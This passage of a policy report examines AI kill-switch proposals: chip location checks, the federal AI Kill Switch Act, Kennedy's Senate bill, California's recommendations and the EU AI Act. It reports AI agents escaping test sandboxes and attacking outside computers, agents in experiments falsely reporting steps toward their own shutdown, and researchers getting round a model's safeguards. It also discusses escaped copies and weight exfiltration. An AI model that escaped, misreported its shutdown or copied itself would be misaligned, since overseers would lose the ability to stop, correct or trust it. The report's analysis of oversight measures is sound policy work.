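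The amendment also says that nothing in it directs the department to require features that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would restrict a chip to a certain area.) Similar language appeared earlier in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). But this language does not forbid the department to require a kill switch. The department would also have to study ways to prevent unauthorized use of chips, and could require stronger mechanisms later. The original Senate bill went further and called for a study of how to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law considered a kill switch in effect. The June amendment omits that phrase.

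Some critics find the location checks themselves too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out that smugglers who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in advance, so Rehman wants random visits. Rehman also notes that the committee's version allowed a year for the first requirements, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill, and that stronger ones might not follow until about four years after enactment.

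Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip bills for the defense package on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed and that Congress could release the text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the June amendment. The other two bills restrict sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections and the move to add all three bills to the defense bill.

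In March the chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

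On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 processors and uses signal delays and server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia can hardly argue that location checks are impossible while it requires them of its own customers. It can still consistently oppose kill switches, because a location check does not shut down a chip.

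Foster also wants a way to control remotely whether chips run. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and keep them from starting up without a proper license. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced processor and a check of that license before the chip could connect. How quickly this could stop a chip would depend on whether the license expired. If the check happened only at startup, a chip that was already running could continue until someone restarted it. Other bills deal with who may order an AI system to shut down and do not depend on a switch in the chip.

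### Older chips and models running elsewhere

A switch built into new chips does not affect chips already in use. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older accelerators takes even longer. The paper cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If that pace continued and every new chip had the switch, the older chips' share would fall to half after 10 months and to about 8 percent after three years. But apart from any that had broken down, the older chips would still provide as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips did at the changeover, which would be plenty to run any model that existed at that time.

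A software version could cover some chips sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding expiring permissions through firmware, the basic software that controls a device's hardware. This might take less than a year on chips that already had certain common security features, as the H100 appeared to. However, someone with physical access to a chip could bypass the check by attacking the hardware.

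The scheme also couldn't control chips from manufacturers outside it, and strict rules might encourage people to buy those chips. Under the June amendment, which has milder requirements, the Commerce Department would try to manage this risk by reviewing foreign competition every year, and it could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies.

An AI system may not stay on the chips that a regulator can stop, because anyone with a copy of the model's files can run it on other suitable hardware. An agent may also have installed ordinary programs on other people's computers, and these would keep running after the agent's chips stopped.

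Even when the model is on chips with a switch, the authorizer must identify those chips among perhaps millions that look the same from outside. Stolen chips don't pose this problem, because the authorizer can reject their requests if they are missing from its records, without knowing where they are. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that existing security tools could contain an AI system as long as defenders knew where it was running. If they don't know, the authorizer has to either leave the model running or halt many chips doing other work, perhaps for a hospital.

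Petrie suggests that later versions could issue permissions for particular models or tasks instead of for the whole chip. A regulator could then stop one model without stopping a data center's other work. But the authorizer would have to approve each new model or task before anyone could run it, and approval mistakes or backlogs would also cause false stops.

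## Laws proposed in 2026 for an AI kill switch

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into computers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within days, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown.

The incident helped the bill but probably did not inspire it. The printed text is dated July 13, the start of the week in which Hugging Face announced the break-in, so drafting had probably begun earlier. The sponsors also had in mind an event in June, when the Commerce Department used a law meant for controlling exports to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

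### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill would cover companies that meet three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

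These rules would not cover a startup with an equally capable model but little revenue, or a company that offers its model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could add smaller companies whose work might advance cyberattacks or weapons.

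### Four required capabilities

CISA would also have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical means to do four things:

1. stop the model from running (the bill uses the technical term "inference");
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the government identifies as a risk;
4. shut the system down.

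The bill does not define "shutting down", so it is unclear what the fourth capability adds to the first. The difference could matter for an agent, because programs it has started on other computers may keep running after its model stops.

When writing the rules, CISA would have to consider graduated measures. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one of its abilities or suspend it, and move customers to a backup system or an earlier version. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

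Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, describes the response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do," but the bill's text is weaker. CISA must consider graduated measures but does not have to adopt them. A government order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not require the government to try a milder measure first.

### From order to appeal

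The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one;
- behavior that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
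- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to carry out the order and confirm to the Secretary that it had done so. It would also have to notify users where practicable, and preserve records of the system's activity and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Keeping the weights makes the shutdown reversible.

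CISA would then verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This is a sensible precaution even if the company is honest, because the company could unknowingly pass on a false report from its AI system. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, some agents falsely reported that they had taken a step toward their own shutdown or restriction.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. If CISA stopped a model by mistake and the company used its full 48 hours, the department could therefore take until a week after the order to respond. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

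Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense in an emergency, because a dangerous model should not keep running while the court considers the case. But the bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could leave a company's customers without a service for months before the court ruled. If orders lapsed after a week or two unless the Secretary renewed them, the government could still act at once, but it would have to justify a long shutdown.

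A company that violated the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it disobeyed an order. In either case, CISA would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard.

### No duty to protect the switch

The bill does not require anyone to secure the shutdown mechanism against intruders, test it before an emergency, or check that an order is genuine. CISA could require these measures in its rules or include them in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill does not oblige it to do either.

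An attacker could forge an email from CISA's director ordering an AI company to shut down its model immediately. Because the company must comply with real orders "as soon as practicable" and could owe $20 million for each day it fails to, its staff would have a strong reason to stop the model first and verify the order afterward. Checking a digital signature or calling a number agreed in advance would expose the forgery within minutes.

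An intruder might also take over an administrator's account, as intruders reportedly did at Stryker, rather than forge an order. The bill would require every covered company to have a control that can cut off all its users, and an intruder could find that control.

The bill would require companies to report a covered incident to the government within 15 days of learning about it. Interference with a lawful shutdown counts as a covered incident no matter who is responsible, including an intruder, an employee or the model itself. Forging a shutdown order, however, does not interfere with a lawful one, and the $100 million threshold counts only damage from the AI system's own conduct. An attacker could therefore use a forged order to take a widely used model offline for a day without the company having to report it under this bill.

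A company might also escape punishment for a switch that did not work. Under the bill, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a routine test, but the clause makes no exception for one found during an emergency, when the government has ordered a shutdown and the model keeps running.

### What the June withdrawal involved

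The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic is the best available evidence of what happens when a government orders a leading model stopped. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* gives Anthropic's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them find security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. On June 12 the department placed export controls on Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5.

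The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Roll Call reports that the department lifted the controls later that month. The models returned on July 1, nearly three weeks after the order, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

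Stopping the models was evidently easy because they ran as a service controlled by one company, which complied. Stopping them only for the intended people proved impossible, so a restriction meant only for them also cut off every American customer.

Lieu uses the episode to argue for the bill. He writes that the government had no graduated options and had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument". But none of the bill's four capabilities would have solved Anthropic's problem, because a company can suspend foreign users' accounts only if it knows which users are foreign. Disabling the models' ability to work on security flaws would have been a better fit, but the Amazon researchers had just bypassed a similar restriction, so officials might not have trusted another one.

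### Whether the bill would have applied

*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both the June and July incidents. That claim is doubtful for both incidents, based on the bill's text as introduced.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing". OpenAI said the break-in at Hugging Face happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills. The company could therefore argue that the government had no power to give it an order. CISA could reply that the agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they had escaped. This is the more natural reading for red-teaming, but the bill never defines "other structured testing". A dispute over that term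 could delay the response to an emergency. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion ends when a system affects anything outside the test.

The June order matches the bill's terms even less closely. Lieu writes that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text requires an incident to have occurred already. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had discovered a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The government would probably have used export controls again, since the bill does not restrict them.

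### Kennedy's bill in the Senate

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a similar requirement in a bill that Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls the AI Emergency Button Act. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request.

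Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the rules first. The gaps in the House bill support him on this point, because a hearing with security engineers would probably have revealed that the bill doesn't protect against forged orders. Kennedy saw little interest among Republicans in regulating AI at all.

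On the morning of the vote attempt, Everett and Gold (2026) had already written in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to start again in the next one.

### California's change of course

In 2024, California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, that included a kill-switch requirement, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The same objection applies to the federal bill's $100 million threshold.

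Newsom revived the idea on September 18, 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend how the law could require a kill switch. He also asked them to recommend independent checks on companies' safety plans and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control.

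Five days later he named four outside advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Another adviser, Jason Goldman, said in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) that the order addressed "whether a model can be reliably shut down". The federal bill is mostly written on the assumption that models can be.

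California published its recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, adds that large developers would have to show that they can shut a model down. They would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

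These proposals improve on the federal bill in two ways. A demonstration would reveal many broken switches before anyone needed them, and a 48-hour deadline would give officials a better chance of learning of an incident in time to act. But a demonstration under normal conditions would not show that the switch could withstand an attack.

The state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system. This would protect a cooperative company from a hasty order, but officials would lose time establishing that a company was refusing rather than just being slow.

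If Congress and California both passed kill switch laws, either government could order a company to shut down a model. If one failed to act against a dangerous model, the other still could, but a mistaken order would also become more likely. Several of the largest AI companies are based in California, so a state order could also make a model unavailable everywhere.

So far these are only recommendations. California legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law."

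### A stop button and security in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. The system must also be resilient against outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This requirement should also protect the stop button, since disabling it would arguably be such an alteration.

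The Act scheduled most of these duties to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to start a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

Different rules apply to the most powerful general-purpose models, which are the main subject of the American proposals. Since August 2025, developers have had to protect these models and the infrastructure they run on against cyberattacks. The Act does not require a stop button for these models, but it allows the Commission to make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

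### The cost to everyone who relies on a model

Shutting down a widely used model would affect many people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses could lose a service they depend on. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage, though a serious enough incident may justify it.

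The sponsors' answer is the graduated framework, which includes the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version helps only if it lacks the fault that caused the incident, and successive models from one developer may well share that fault. A company that builds its products on one model could prepare by testing them on a competitor's, but it would then be paying to maintain an alternative it might never need.

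Lieu also argues that kill switches are routine, citing factories, subways, power grids, jet skis and the remote erasure of stolen iPhones. Most of these stop one machine or one train. A better comparison is smart electricity meters, which worried Anderson and Fuloria because one command could disconnect a whole population. Subways are also an awkward precedent, because few emergency brake pulls in New York are for real emergencies.

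Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, expects developers who can shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers in more sensitive markets. That may be true if the developer controls the switch, but customers may be warier of one that the government can also use.

### How a government could misuse the power

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch in the proposal is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The worry applies to any administration, because a president might want to punish a company that had criticized the government, help a competitor, or silence a chatbot that gave unwelcome answers before an election.

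The bill includes some safeguards. The Secretary must identify an incident and keep the order proportionate. The Secretary must also report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company sues, but these two checks apply only after the model has stopped. The Secretary must consult two officials before issuing the order, but both, like the Secretary, serve the president. No judge or independent body has to approve the order.

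The bill's definition of an incident is also loose enough to give an official a pretext. Loss of control includes a system pursuing an unintended goal by disobeying its operator in any "high-stakes context", which the bill does not define. Language models misread instructions every day, and a hostile official could present an ordinary mistake in a bank's or hospital's software as a loss of control. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, which protects trade secrets but would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an order was justified.

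Lieu's strongest reply is that the government has already stopped two models without any of these safeguards. Under the bill, an order would at least need a stated ground, and the company would have deadlines for an appeal. But the bill adds a new power without limiting the old one, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could go back to export controls.

Requiring a judge to approve a shutdown order within a day or two after it is issued would reduce the risk of political misuse without delaying an urgent stop. The FBI got a judge's approval before deleting malware from strangers' computers, so it would be odd to require less for shutting down a service that millions of people use.

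Lieu also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. Those voters would not necessarily support letting the Secretary of Homeland Security use it, which is the part of the bill critics fear.

### Why a company might not press the button

DW notes that the law would still depend on the cooperation of profit-seeking private companies. Even when the government orders a shutdown, the company operates the switch, and shutting down costs it money immediately.

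The maximum fine of $20 million a day would exceed the revenue lost in a shutdown only if the company earns less than $7.3 billion a year from its model. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an order could cost it more than 14 times the revenue it would keep. For a company that earns $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, the fine is only about a quarter of that revenue. The penalty is therefore weakest against the largest companies, whose models are likely to affect the most people. Setting the fine as a share of revenue would avoid this.

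A company would gain less than the model's revenue by refusing, because running the model also costs money. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law, and victims could sue. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a company that had ignored an order to stop would be in a much worse position in such a case. A company is therefore less likely to refuse openly than to delay. It might spend a day arguing about what was "practicable", or choose the mildest measure that could pass for compliance.

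Companies have even less reason to stop a model before anyone orders them to. An unnecessary shutdown is certain to harm the company, while the harm from waiting may never happen or may fall on somebody else. Neither the federal bill nor the published summaries of California's report include any protection for a company that stops its model in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

### Switches that the developer does not hold

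An AI developer controls only some of the places where someone could interrupt its system. The table applies Feldgoise and colleagues' levels of intervention to the federal bill.

| Where the system can be stopped | Who usually holds the switch | Narrow and broad use | Could an order under the bill reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The developer or a cloud company | Suspend one account, or every user | Yes, if the company is covered |
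| Software that connects a model to tools | The company that makes or runs the software | Block one program, or all of them | Only if that company is covered |
| Network | Internet providers and network operators | Block one address, or many | Generally not |
| Data center | The owner of the building or the chips | Disconnect one chip, or the whole site | Only if the owner is covered |
| Copy on someone else's computer | Whoever controls that computer | Stop one copy, or find and stop them all | Generally not |

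Stopping an escaped agent may require action in several rows at once, but the Secretary could give orders only to "the covered entity at issue". The bill would not let the Secretary order an internet provider to block the agent's traffic, and it would not require CISA to keep a list of whom to call.

Downloaded copies of a model are the hardest to shut down, because developers who publish their models' weights cannot recall them. The bill might not cover a developer that only publishes weights, since it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. CISA would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but no definition would give developers control over copies on other people's computers. An expiring permission built into AI chips could stop some of these copies, but not those on older chips.

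The bill treats an AI system's unauthorized access to its own weights as a sign of lost control. A report of such access could alert the government before the system copied itself elsewhere, provided the company noticed the access and reported it well before the 15-day deadline. Shutting down the original system would not stop a copy already running on another company's machines.
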